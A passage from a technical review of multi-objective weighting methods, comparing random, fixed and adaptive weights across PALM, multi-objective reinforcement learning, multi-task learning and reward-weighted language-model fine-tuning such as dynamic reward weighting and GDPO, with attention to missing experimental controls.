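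HelpSteer shows the same pattern less strongly. Its four-policy even portfolio should consist of the four corners, and that portfolio's worst gap is 15.9%. Adding one random draw to the corners would therefore give a worst gap of at most 15.9%, compared with 41.3% for five random draws and 6.8% for PALM. PALM's lead might shrink to about a quarter of its size, though 15.9% is still more than twice PALM's gap. RLVR-GSM is the exception, because the corners do slightly worse there than two random policies. It is the better test of whether PALM picks good weights in the interior, and PALM's lead there is clear but much smaller in percentage points.

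The published error bars measure only uncertainty about the test weights, not how lucky or unlucky the random portfolios were. Kim and colleagues resampled the test weights 5,000 times and averaged the results of the random portfolios within each resample. For four random policies on Safety Alignment, this gave 53.2% with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. Another set of random portfolios could easily have an average outside that range, particularly if some of them landed near a corner.

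The comparison between PALM and evenly spaced weights has better support. Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds. With five HelpSteer policies, PALM's worst gap ranged from 5.5% to 8.0%, while the even portfolio's ranged from 14.4% to 14.9%. They left random weights out of this analysis, saying those results were already averages over several seeds. But an average doesn't show how much results could vary for a developer with only one random portfolio.

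### What the extra training runs may have bought

PALM trained 11 or 12 HelpSteer policies and kept five, while the random baseline trained five and kept them all. The difference is larger if we include the initial experiment, in which Kim and colleagues compared five searches to choose PALM's settings. Those searches trained 6, 7, 9, 9 and 11 policies, for a total of 42, or somewhat fewer if they shared policies such as the corners. A developer who already knew good settings would not need to repeat that work, but one with a new set of rewards might.

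More random draws alone would probably not close the gap on HelpSteer. The worst gap for random weights was 62.8% with two policies, 50.5% with three, 43.4% with four and 41.3% with five. If this slow decline continued, twelve random policies would still have a worst gap of 25% to 30%. This rough extrapolation is based on three random portfolios and does not apply to twelve policies that include the corners.

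Kim and colleagues ran an ablation that partly controls for the training budget. Their variant, Uniform+PALM, replaces the hybrid grid with an evenly spaced one of the same size but keeps the lazy search and the pruning. On HelpSteer it trained 10 to 12 policies for its portfolio of five, almost the same number as PALM. Its worst gap was 9.8%, compared with 6.8% for PALM and 14.6% for five evenly spaced weights without a search. The hybrid grid therefore reduces the worst gap by three percentage points, or almost a third, but PALM's lead over random weights is more than 34 points, so most of it must come from elsewhere.

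On Safety Alignment with four policies, Uniform+PALM matched PALM's 0.04%, but it needed 12 mixtures where PALM needed eight. On Helpful Assistants with six policies, it had 0.7%, compared with almost zero for PALM. RLVR-GSM gives the clearest evidence for the hybrid grid. With two policies and the same two training seeds, the worst gap was 2.1% for PALM and 4.4% for Uniform+PALM. The hybrid grid used there, the 13-point one described above, has fewer weights near the corners than an even grid, so its advantage on this task cannot come from finer coverage of lopsided preferences, which is the usual argument for it.

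On HelpSteer, pruning matters more than the grid. When Kim and colleagues kept PALM's pool of candidates but chose the final five policies by clustering instead of the greedy rule, the worst gap rose from 6.8% to 13.8% with one clustering method and 16.1% with another. Five evenly spaced weights fell between the two, at 14.6%. A pool of a dozen policies is therefore valuable only if the developer picks well from it, as the greedy rule does.

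That result makes the missing control more interesting, because the greedy rule works the same way however the candidates were produced. A developer could train policies at the four corners and at eight random weight vectors, then use PALM's pruning and validation weights to keep five. Including the corners is also useful because the straight-line bound applies only to weights that lie between trained ones. If this portfolio matched PALM's, the benefit would come from training more policies and selecting among them, whereas a better result from PALM would be due to its search. On the two MOD tasks, the control would only require evaluating a few more mixtures, with no training.

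### Guided weights in reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning were choosing weights adaptively well before anyone tried it on language models. They usually test on simulated robots, with rewards such as speed and energy use. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) compares guided and random weights fairly directly.

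They divide the weight simplex into slices, ten for two objectives and 36 for three, and train one steerable policy in each. At every stage of training, a statistical model predicts how much each objective would improve if training continued at a given weight vector. The guided method picks the ten vectors in each slice with the best predicted hypervolume, adding a bonus for uncertain predictions to encourage exploration. A second version omits the bonus. A random version draws weights uniformly within the slice and redraws them at regular intervals. A fixed version trains each policy at one weight vector throughout.

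The table shows their hypervolumes, averaged over three runs, as a percentage of the result for random weights.

| Task (number of objectives) | Guided, with bonus | Guided, without bonus | One fixed vector per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (2) | 116 | 104 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah (2) | 136 | 132 | 93 |
| Walker2d (2) | 115 | 112 | 98 |
| Ant (2) | 185 | 142 | 92 |
| Hopper (2) | 101 | 104 | 96 |
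| Hopper (3) | 118 | 98 | 91 |

The guided method with the bonus performed best on all six tasks, by 1% to 85%. Without the bonus, it did slightly worse than random weights on the task with three objectives. Random weights beat fixed ones on every task, so varying the weights helps somewhat even without guidance, but on most tasks guidance added considerably more.

Three runs are few for reinforcement learning, where results vary a lot between seeds. A fair control would also draw from the same candidate weights as the guided versions. With two objectives, the guided versions chose from weights in steps of 0.01, while the random version is listed with steps of 0.1. Extra evaluation points can raise hypervolume but never lower it, so if Shi and colleagues evaluated each version at its own candidates, the guided ones had ten times as many chances to score well.

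They also tested PGMORL, an earlier guided method, which had a lower hypervolume than random weights on all six tasks. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* describes PGMORL as keeping a population of policies, predicting how each would improve at various weights, and training the pairs of policy and weight vector with the largest predicted gain. PGMORL's hypervolume was 94% of the random version's on Ant but only 3% on the two-objective Hopper, a difference far too large for the choice of weights to explain. Shi and colleagues attribute their versions' lead partly to PPO, a standard training algorithm, but PGMORL also uses a form of PPO. Other differences in the implementation or the policies must matter, so the comparison can't be used to judge guidance.

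Other methods look for weights at which a portfolio can be proved incomplete. For any set of policies, the best policy changes at certain weight vectors. Researchers call these vectors and the corners of the simplex *corner weights*, though "switching weights" is a less confusing name for the ones in the interior. The policy set's largest loss always occurs at a corner or a switching weight, so a search can ignore every other weight vector.

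In the four-policy example, training at the corners produces Policies 1 and 3, and the best choice between them switches at equal weights. Training at equal weights produces Policy 2. The best choice among the three policies now switches at weights of 0.29 and 0.71. Training at those weights finds nothing better, which proves that the set is complete after five runs. Five uniform random draws would find all three useful policies 59% of the time, and the developer couldn't tell whether they had. Guided search therefore has an advantage, at least when training reliably finds the best policy.

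With more policies there are many switching weights, and methods differ in which they try first. Optimistic Linear Support ranks them by the largest improvement still possible. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, argue that this estimate is often far too optimistic and wastes training. Their method, GPI-LS, ranks weights by a guaranteed improvement instead. It combines the existing policies into one that, in each situation, takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of them for the given weights. The combined policy is never worse than the best existing policy, and its advantage over that policy is a lower bound on what training can gain. Alegre and colleagues prove that the search finds a complete set in finitely many steps if training is optimal, and that if each run ends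 within ε of the optimum, the final set is also within ε of the optimum at every weight vector.

In Alegre and colleagues' experiments, GPI-LS quickly reduced its largest loss to nearly zero on two tasks, a submarine treasure hunt and a mining cart task with three objectives. Envelope, a method that trains on random weights, did worse and varied more between runs. They attribute this to the random weights. But Envelope also updates its value estimates by a different rule, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the weights, even though all methods on the mining task shared a network architecture and hyperparameters. On that task, Envelope also ended with slightly higher expected utility than a method guided by Optimistic Linear Support. GPI-LS with random weights in place of its ranking would have been a simple and much more informative baseline.

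These results only partly transfer to language models. Guidance in reinforcement learning often operates over many stages of training, and a poor prediction at one stage can be corrected at the next. A developer who fine-tunes a separate language model for each weight vector makes perhaps ten decisions, so there are fewer chances to correct a poor one. The proofs also require each training run to end close to the best policy for its weights, and noisy fine-tuning can make a switching weight look unpromising when it isn't.

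### Maximizing hypervolume without choosing weights

It is possible to train a varied set of policies without choosing any weights. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, train several policies together and reward the set for its hypervolume. For two policies with scores (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), measured from zero, their method HaM maximizes

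a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ − min(a₁, b₁) × min(a₂, b₂)

This is the total area of the two policies' rectangles minus their overlap. The first two terms push both policies towards the front, and the last pushes them apart. For example, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) score 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.32, while two copies of (0.9, 0.2) score 0.18.

Mukherjee and colleagues motivate this by criticizing random weights. Two random vectors may be similar by chance, and even different vectors may lead to similar policies when each policy is trained separately. Evenly spaced weights would solve the first problem, but no spacing rule can prevent the second, which makes it a better reason to train policies jointly.

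However, HaM learns from a fixed set of responses, and a policy's score in the formula is the log-probability it assigns to those responses, weighted by their rewards on an objective and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, not its average reward. A set of policies with a large hypervolume on these scores may not have a large one on the rewards of the responses the policies generate.

By default, HaM trains five policies, which share one language model and differ only in their final layer. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with separate models trained on weighted sums. They picked the weights by hand, using 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for two objectives and ten vectors for three. They tested four combinations of objectives in three setups each, with models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. HaM's plotted front dominated the weighted-sum front in eight of the twelve cases, and neither front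 dominated in the other four.

The baseline had more training compute this time, because training five policies with a shared model takes about as much compute as training one weighted-sum model. That makes HaM's record more impressive than PALM's lead, which came with unequal compute. But the fronts are hard to interpret, because Mukherjee and colleagues grouped 200 prompts into clusters and plotted a point for every combination of policy and cluster. A front can therefore look wide because the prompts differ, even if the policies behave alike. The comparison also changes both the architecture and the objective. A test of joint training alone would keep the shared model with five final layers and train each of those layers on its own randomly weighted sum of the same scores.

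## Random weights against adaptive weighting in multi-task learning

PALM and similar methods choose weights before a training run, whereas adaptive methods change them while a single model trains. Researchers in multi-task learning have argued since 2021 about whether adapting the weights helps. The argument mixes three claims: that random weights perform as well as adaptive ones, that equal weights do, and that tuned fixed weights do. The evidence is strongest for the claim about tuned fixed weights. Equal weights perform about as well as adaptive ones on easy benchmarks but much worse on some harder ones, and random weights mostly perform like equal ones.

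### Random loss weighting and random gradient weighting

Networks in this literature usually have shared layers followed by a separate output head for each task. *Loss-balancing* methods weight the tasks' losses, which changes the updates to both the shared layers and the heads. *Gradient-balancing* methods change only the updates to the shared layers, often to stop tasks from pulling them in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues built a random control for each kind. The control for loss balancing is *random loss weighting*, the procedure described earlier, which generates the losses' weights by passing normal draws through a softmax before every update.

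With three tasks, for example, draws of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2 give weights of 0.51, 0.11 and 0.38. *Random gradient weighting* draws its weights the same way but applies them only to the shared layers, so each head learns from its own unweighted loss.

Both random weighting procedures amount to equal weighting plus noise, because every task has the same average weight. With two tasks, a weight's standard deviation is about 0.26 at any one step, but its average over 1,000 steps is nearly always between 0.48 and 0.52. Any gain over equal weighting must therefore come from the noise.

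Lin and colleagues prove two theorems about this noise. The convergence theorem assumes that every task's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which is not true of deep networks. With a small enough step size, training then approaches the optimum at a steady rate until it is within a certain radius. Random weighting may need more steps than equal weighting.

The other theorem concerns escape from sharp minima, narrow valleys in the loss that often generalize worse than flat ones. It replaces strong convexity with the weaker condition that gradient descent on the loss, averaged over the noise, must lead towards the minimum in question. It also assumes that the noise is bounded and that the gradients change smoothly. Under these assumptions, training probably ends close to that minimum. But the bound on this distance grows with the noise, so the theorem alone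 gives no reason to prefer random weights. The case for them rests on a further argument that more noise smooths away sharp minima and leaves only flat ones.

If flat minima are the source of the benefit, developers can look for them directly. *Improving Multi-task Learning via Seeking Task-based Flat Regions* (Phan, Tran and colleagues, 2023) does this by finding, for each task, the nearby parameters where the loss is highest and using the gradient there. The technique works with existing rules for combining the tasks' gradients.

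### Small gains over twelve adaptive methods

Lin and colleagues compared random weights with four loss-balancing and eight gradient-balancing methods. Their main test used NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with 795 training images and three tasks: labelling the parts of a scene, estimating depth and predicting surface orientation. They scored each method by its average relative improvement over equal weights.

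Random loss weighting gained 1.04%, while the best of the four loss-balancing methods gained 0.76%. Only two of the eight gradient-balancing methods gained more than random loss weighting, CAGrad with 1.36% and RotoGrad with 1.19%. Random gradient weighting gained 0.62% and beat five of the eight. PCGrad, a well-known method that removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, did slightly worse than equal weights.

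These differences are small. The 1.04% gain for random loss weighting includes a rise in the main segmentation score from 53.77 to 54.11 and a fall in depth error from 0.3845 to 0.3809. The comparison table does not include the variation between runs, so a lead of 0.28 percentage points over the best loss-balancing method could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for a gain over equal weights is stronger on this dataset. Lin and colleagues tried five distributions, with eight runs each, and all five beat equal weights. Two passed normal or uniform draws through a softmax, and a third was a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 1. The other two switched tasks on and off, one by including each task with probability one half and the other by choosing exactly one task at each step. Training on one random task at a time did slightly better than normal draws, but its results varied more,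 and it converged more slowly on a dataset with 40 tasks.

Random weights also did well on two multilingual problems from the XTREME benchmark, where each of four languages counts as a task. In paraphrase identification, random loss weighting had the highest average accuracy, at 90.25% against 90.00% for equal weights. With about 2,000 test examples per language, the gap is roughly 20 answers in 8,000. The sampling error of a single accuracy here is about 0.3 percentage points, although the error of a difference is somewhat smaller when both models answer the same questions. In labelling parts of speech, random gradient weighting had the highest average score, at 91.16 against 90.53 for equal weights.

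Random weighting did less well on CelebA, which has 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces. Random loss weighting scored 90.73% and equal weights 90.70%, while random gradient weighting came last of all the methods with 90.00%, so noise in the weights does not reliably help.

Lin and colleagues ran the twelve adaptive methods with the hyperparameters from their original papers, without retuning them. That choice alone could account for gaps of this size. But adding random loss weighting to each of the eight gradient-balancing methods improved all eight on NYUv2, so the success of random weights cannot be dismissed as a result of weak baselines. CAGrad, for instance, went from 1.36% to 2.20%. This suggests that random weights act as a regularizer, a technique that reduces overfitting, and a regularizer can help whether or not an adaptive rule is useful.

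### Equal weights with ordinary regularization

If adaptive methods also work mainly as regularizers, regularizers that take less compute should be able to replace them. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* by training on the plain sum of the losses, which gives every task the same weight. They added standard techniques such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping, and tuned the regularization for the adaptive methods too. They compared this baseline with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, GradDrop and two versions of random loss weighting.

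None of the competing methods consistently beat the plain sum on three image datasets or on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. In most comparisons the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, but with few runs, intervals can overlap even when one method is better. The CelebA experiment had only three runs per method. The results rule out a large, dependable advantage for these adaptive methods on these benchmarks, but not a small one.

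The differences in training time were much clearer. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum, because it computes a separate gradient over the shared parameters for every task. Random loss weighting took about 5% longer than the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took roughly 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop each took more than a week.

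Kurin and colleagues also looked for the regularizing effect by removing all explicit regularization on CelebA. The adaptive methods began to overfit later than the plain sum, much as a model with weight decay would. They give two explanations. Some methods can stop before they have minimized the total loss. MGDA, for example, looks for a direction that improves every task, and stops wherever two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Other methods, including GradDrop and random weighting, add noise.

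Kurin and colleagues ran a random control on a single rule in GradDrop. GradDrop masks entries of the tasks' gradients at random, with probabilities that depend on whether the gradients have the same sign at each entry. Replacing this with random masking that ignored the signs gave closely matching results on CelebA. The random masking, rather than the sign rule, seems to have mattered there. This control is more informative than a comparison between whole methods because it removes only the sign rule, which GradDrop's inventors considered the important part.

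### Fixed weights after a search

Equal weights are only one choice of fixed weights, and often a poor one. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared adaptive methods with a front of models trained with different fixed weights. In their main experiment, one small network learned to translate English into both French and Chinese. They set the weights through sampling, so a language with a weight of 0.3 supplied 30% of the training examples on average. Nine mixtures and six learning rates gave 54 models per front.

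MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad, IMTL and random loss weighting each found a trade-off on this front that fixed weights could also reach, and none went beyond the front. In most runs of the four adaptive methods, the weights hardly changed during training, so these methods were close to fixed weighting.

Fixed weights did better still when one language had much less data. Xin and colleagues paired French, with about 41 million examples, with Romanian, which had about 610,000. Sampling rates of roughly 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both languages at once. The adaptive methods stayed near equal weights and generalized considerably worse. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with segmentation and depth tasks, most of the best trade-offs had a segmentation weight below 0.2, because the segmentation loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss. Xin and colleagues point out that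 this contradicts Kurin and colleagues' finding that equal weights are good enough. Both groups agree that the adaptive methods of the time added little, but they disagree about whether developers still need to tune the weights.

Xin and colleagues also measured how much careless tuning can distort a comparison. They simulated developers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the previous one. The best result varied with the starting rate, with a standard deviation six to seven times as large as the variation between random seeds. Repeating a method with several seeds therefore doesn't show that a small lead is real if the learning rates tried were far apart. This is a serious problem for rankings like the one on NYUv2, where many methods are within a percentage point of each other.

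The main weakness of the argument for fixed weights is that a developer needs many runs to trace a Pareto front, while an adaptive method gives an answer in one run, apart from hyperparameter tuning. Running nine mixtures is feasible for two tasks, but for eleven tasks a grid in steps of 0.1 has 184,756 weight vectors.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, used population-based training to reduce the computation needed to search for loss weights. They trained 12 models in parallel, each with different loss weights. Every few epochs, they replaced the worst models with copies of the best ones and randomly changed the copies' loss weights. They then trained a new model with the loss weights the search found.

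The paper's largest gain was on DomainNet, where a network recognizes 345 kinds of object in six styles of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. The searched weights reached an average accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.5% to 45.1% for five adaptive methods. They improved accuracy on four of the six styles and lowered it on the other two, so part of the gain came from a different trade-off. With a wider network, the lead over equal weights shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4. Royer and colleagues caution that the adaptive methods were not designed for problems where the task stays the same and only the images differ. On eight groups of CelebA attributes, the results were effectively tied, at 91.28% for the best search, 91.23% for equal weights and 91.27% for the best adaptive method.

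These main comparisons lack the obvious random baseline, which is to draw 12 fixed weight vectors at random, train a model with each and keep the best on validation data. Without it, we can't tell how much of the DomainNet gain came from the evolutionary search and how much from trying many weights. Royer and colleagues also found that good weights for one network usually remained good for larger and smaller networks of the same family, so a developer could run a random or evolutionary search on a small model first.

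### Trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach

Xin and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that if every loss is convex, every point on the Pareto front can be reached with some fixed weighting. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't rule out adaptive methods finding trade-offs that no fixed weighting can reach. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that such trade-offs exist even in very simple networks.

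The analysis covers linear networks with one shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as tasks, the network can fit every task as well as a separate linear model could. The Pareto front then shrinks to a single point, which fixed weights can reach. With fewer units, the tasks compete. With only one unit, the network compresses each input into a single number, and each task's head can only rescale that number or flip its sign. The possible sign flips divide the achievable results into several curved surfaces, which can meet in a valley. A balanced compromise may lie in that valley, and no weighted sum would select it, for the same reason as in the dented front discussed earlier.

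Hu and colleagues show that, with one hidden unit and under mild technical assumptions, fixed weights can reach the whole Pareto front if and only if we can choose a sign for each task so that no two tasks' best predictions are negatively correlated. Suppose three tasks all have correlations of −0.2 with each other. Flipping the sign of one task makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative, and no other choice of signs works. If the best predictions point in random directions, the condition becomes very unlikely to hold as the number of tasks grows.

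They checked this on a robot-arm dataset by training 100,000 networks on three tasks, each with fixed task weights drawn at random. The results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the Pareto front, leaving much of the balanced middle empty. MGDA and a variant of it each found a solution there. More random draws would not have filled the gap, because it comes from using a weighted sum.

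The experiment used a single hidden unit, which makes the tasks compete far more than they would in a typical deep network. The theory covers only that case and the case with one unit fewer than there are tasks. Hu and colleagues say they do not aim to refute Xin and colleagues' experiments, which they regard as highly valuable. They object that the convex theorem cannot explain why fixed weights did so well on deep networks. Xin and colleagues had chosen a small translation model to make the tasks compete, and the adaptive methods still found nothing beyond the fixed-weight front. Such networks may have trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach, but an adaptive method has to find them to be useful.

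### Harder problems and newer methods

The 2022 comparisons left out several newer methods and relied heavily on benchmarks where equal weights do well. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) revisited the question with harder problems and 16 methods, including equal weights and two versions of random loss weighting. In their first test, a network had to classify one of two overlaid handwritten digits and reconstruct the other. They searched 42 combinations of learning rate and dropout for each method, training five models per combination, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the results.

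The table shows the average change in performance compared with training a separate model for each task (higher is better).

| Problem | Equal weights | Random weights (normal draws) | Fixed weights taken from an adaptive run | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two different tasks | −9.0% | −9.8% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | not tested | 0.1% | 0.6% |
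| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7% | not tested | −53.7% | −53.6% |

On the digits, random weights failed in the same way as equal weights. Models trained with either one classified almost as well as a separate model, but their reconstruction was 17% worse with equal weights and 19% worse with normal random draws. We should expect this if the problem is the balance between tasks, because random weighting has the same average balance as equal weighting. Eight adaptive methods lost only 2.1% to 4.2% on average. The best two, CAGrad and RotoGrad, were also the only methods to beat random loss weighting on NYUv2.

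Not every adaptive rule helped. Uncertainty weighting, which gives less weight to tasks with noisier predictions, lost 13.7% on the digits, worse than random weights. On the molecules, Auto-Lambda did worse than equal weights, while Nash-MTL, which treats the choice of update as a bargaining problem between tasks, did best. A random baseline helps identify harmful rules here, but it is a weak standard when the tasks need unequal weights.

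Gama and Grassi also explain why earlier studies found so little difference. When both tasks were digit classification, or both were digit reconstruction, the adaptive methods mostly chose weights near 0.5 and performed like equal weighting. On street scenes, equal weighting performed about as well as IMTL with two tasks. It fell behind when they added a third task, and further behind when they increased the number of object classes from 7 to 19.

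These differences tracked a measurement by Gama and Grassi, the cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the average gradient. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights were good enough, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. This evidence covers only a handful of problems, but developers could compute the similarity with little effort before deciding whether equal weights are a sufficient baseline.

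The fixed weights in the table come close to the best adaptive method on all three problems. This supports the claim that good weights don't need to keep changing during training, and Gama and Grassi observed that the adaptive methods' weights settled down later in training. The result doesn't show that a developer could have found the fixed weights without an adaptive method, because Gama and Grassi averaged them from adaptive runs and considered a grid search impractical. The fixed weights were also less stable on the molecules, where results from one set ranged from about −50% to −95% across runs.

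*AutoScale* (2025) starts from a similar view. It cites several large studies in which fixed weights match or beat adaptive methods, describes the open problem as finding those weights efficiently, and proposes a way to do so within a single training run. Some applied researchers have concluded more simply that adaptive weighting is unnecessary. *AHA* (2025), a paper on video highlight detection, cites such studies to justify a fixed weighted sum.

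The choice of base optimizer, the algorithm that turns a combined gradient into a parameter update, further complicates the comparison. Most of the studies above used Adam or stochastic gradient descent. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, handles several tasks well by itself. Its framework for using such optimizers also improved most of the adaptive methods it was combined with. An adaptive method's lead under one optimizer may therefore shrink or grow under another.

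Recent papers differ in whether they include random weights as a baseline. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) tests random loss weighting alongside equal weights and two adaptive methods. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares its new optimizer with seven others at their default hyperparameters, none of which uses random weights. It argues that rescaling losses cannot help when tasks' gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. Royer and colleagues had found that such conflicts often become more common late in training while the loss keeps falling, so the number of conflicts a method removes is poor evidence that it produces a better model.

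## Testing methods that adapt reward weights while a language model trains

Adaptive weighting is easier to justify in reinforcement fine-tuning than in much of multi-task learning, because a language model learns some rewards far faster than others. It can shorten its answers quickly, while its accuracy on mathematics problems improves slowly. Under fixed weights, a reward that has stopped improving keeps the same weight in every update. Adaptive methods try to shift that weight to other rewards. But changing the weights during training also changes their average, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the new average.

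### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu, Jiang and seven colleagues propose two rules in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. Hypervolume-guided weighting is for developers who already have a weight vector. After each update, the program evaluates the model on validation data and computes ΔHV, the hypervolume that the new checkpoint adds to the earlier undominated ones. At the next step it multiplies every response's weighted sum by a common factor:

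reward = (0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)) × (w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d)

The factor is 0.5 when the checkpoint adds nothing and 0.65 when it adds 0.1, and it approaches 2 for very large gains.

Because all objectives share this factor, the balance between them never changes, and training only becomes stronger or weaker overall. With GRPO, even that effect should vanish because its normalization cancels any common factor, so rewards of 1 and 3 give the same training signal as rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. The factor can matter only if the reward includes a drift penalty. Yet GRPO runs with and without the factor differed by up to 0.018 in accuracy and 82 tokens in response length, which probably reflects how much two nearly equivalent runs can differ.

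Gradient-based weighting does change the balance. It starts from equal weights and updates them at every step:

w_i ← w_i × exp(η I_i / μ), then divide all the weights by their sum

I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J₁ + … + ∇J_d)

Here ∇J_i is the gradient for objective i, η is a learning rate, and a larger μ makes the weights move more slowly. The influence I_i is large when an objective has a steep gradient that points the same way as the others. A small training step raises the unweighted sum of all objectives by an amount proportional to w₁I₁ + … + w_d I_d. The rule increases this amount while penalizing large changes in the weights. Because the sum is unweighted, the rule suits a developer who values all objectives equally.

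Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (0, −1) for conciseness. They add up to (3, 0), so the influences are 6, 3 and 0. If η/μ is 0.1, one update changes equal weights to 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. Doubling a reward doubles its gradient, so an objective can gain weight merely because of its units.

### Gains over three fixed weightings

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of math problems, with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The baselines used fixed weights on these rewards: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), equal weights, or (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). The table gives GRPO results, averaged over each run's undominated checkpoints. The last row comes from the separate experiment on the hypervolume rule.

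| Weights | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.5 on accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, 0.25 on accuracy | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, 0.25 on accuracy (hypervolume experiment) | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

In its own experiment, gradient-based weighting matched the best accuracy with responses more than a fifth shorter. But fixed weights did about as well in the other experiment, which used a constant learning rate and standard clipping (a limit on how far one update can move the policy). The gradient experiment used a decaying rate and almost no clipping. With RLOO, another training algorithm, the same fixed weights gave slightly more accurate and shorter answers than the gradient-based rule, though less clear ones. The rule's advantage may therefore depend on training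 settings that worked poorly for fixed weights.

The choice of fixed weights is also a problem. During training, the rule cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy. None of the fixed baselines gave conciseness less than 0.25, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights needed to change during training. Computing separate gradients also takes time. A gradient-based run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14 for a hypervolume-guided run. If a fixed-weight run also takes about 14 hours, a developer could train five fixed-weight models in the time of three gradient-based runs.

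The team trained each method three times with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm whose results varied widely between runs at a constant learning rate, and reported the run that converged fastest. Reporting only that run hides the variation between runs, which readers need to judge small leads.

Dynamic weighting also produced better plotted fronts on algebra problems, on a database-coding task with rewards for accuracy and security, and with three other models. The gains were limited on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses were consistently less accurate. Lu, Jiang and their colleagues suspect that pretraining had already saturated these models' performance, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some of the objectives.

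### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, leave the stated weights alone and change the order of operations. Like Ichihara and colleagues' MO-GRPO, GDPO normalizes each reward within the group of responses to a prompt before adding them up. It then normalizes again over the whole batch:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k)

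A = w₁A₁ + … + w_d A_d

Â = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε)

Â is the *advantage*, the signal that makes a response more or less likely, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model writes two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first response earns neither. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. Before the batch step, GDPO also gives −0.71 and 0.71 if the second earns one reward, but it gives −1.41 and 1.41 if the second earns both, so satisfying both rewards counts for more.

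GDPO also adapts reward weights, because it divides each reward by its standard deviation σ_k, giving the raw reward an effective weight of w_k/σ_k. The ratio between effective weights therefore changes with every prompt. For example, if four of eight responses are correct and seven have the right format, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.33, so at equal stated weights, format gets 1.5 times the effective weight of correctness. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, adopts GDPO because high-variance rewards can otherwise dominate the total.

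In five runs that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, GDPO reached higher correctness and format rewards than GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's correctness gains but failed to teach the model the format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate training with either version of GRPO. Rescaling both rewards once, before training, might have fixed much of this. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's with one small model and up to 2.3% higher with another.

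Random weighting is an unusually close control for GDPO. If a GRPO run picks one reward at random for each prompt and ignores the rest, its advantage is A_k for the chosen reward k, and the average over all choices is (A₁ + … + A_d)/d. Apart from clipping and the batch step, this average equals GDPO's advantage with equal weights, up to a constant factor. Random choice should therefore correct for differences in reward scale as GDPO does, but with more noise.

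Liu and colleagues also warn that the stated weights may not control the outcome. If one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of its weight. They propose giving the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold, for example by rewarding a short answer only if it is correct.

### Nine algorithms on the same problems

Lu and Jiang make the broadest comparison, covering their own method, COVER, and nine other algorithms. Four of the nine, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, come from multi-task learning and combine gradients. The other five combine rewards: equal fixed weights, gradient-based dynamic weighting, a smoothed Tchebycheff scalarization, a Lagrangian method that raises the weight of any objective below a required level, and PAMA, which adapts MGDA's principle to rewards.

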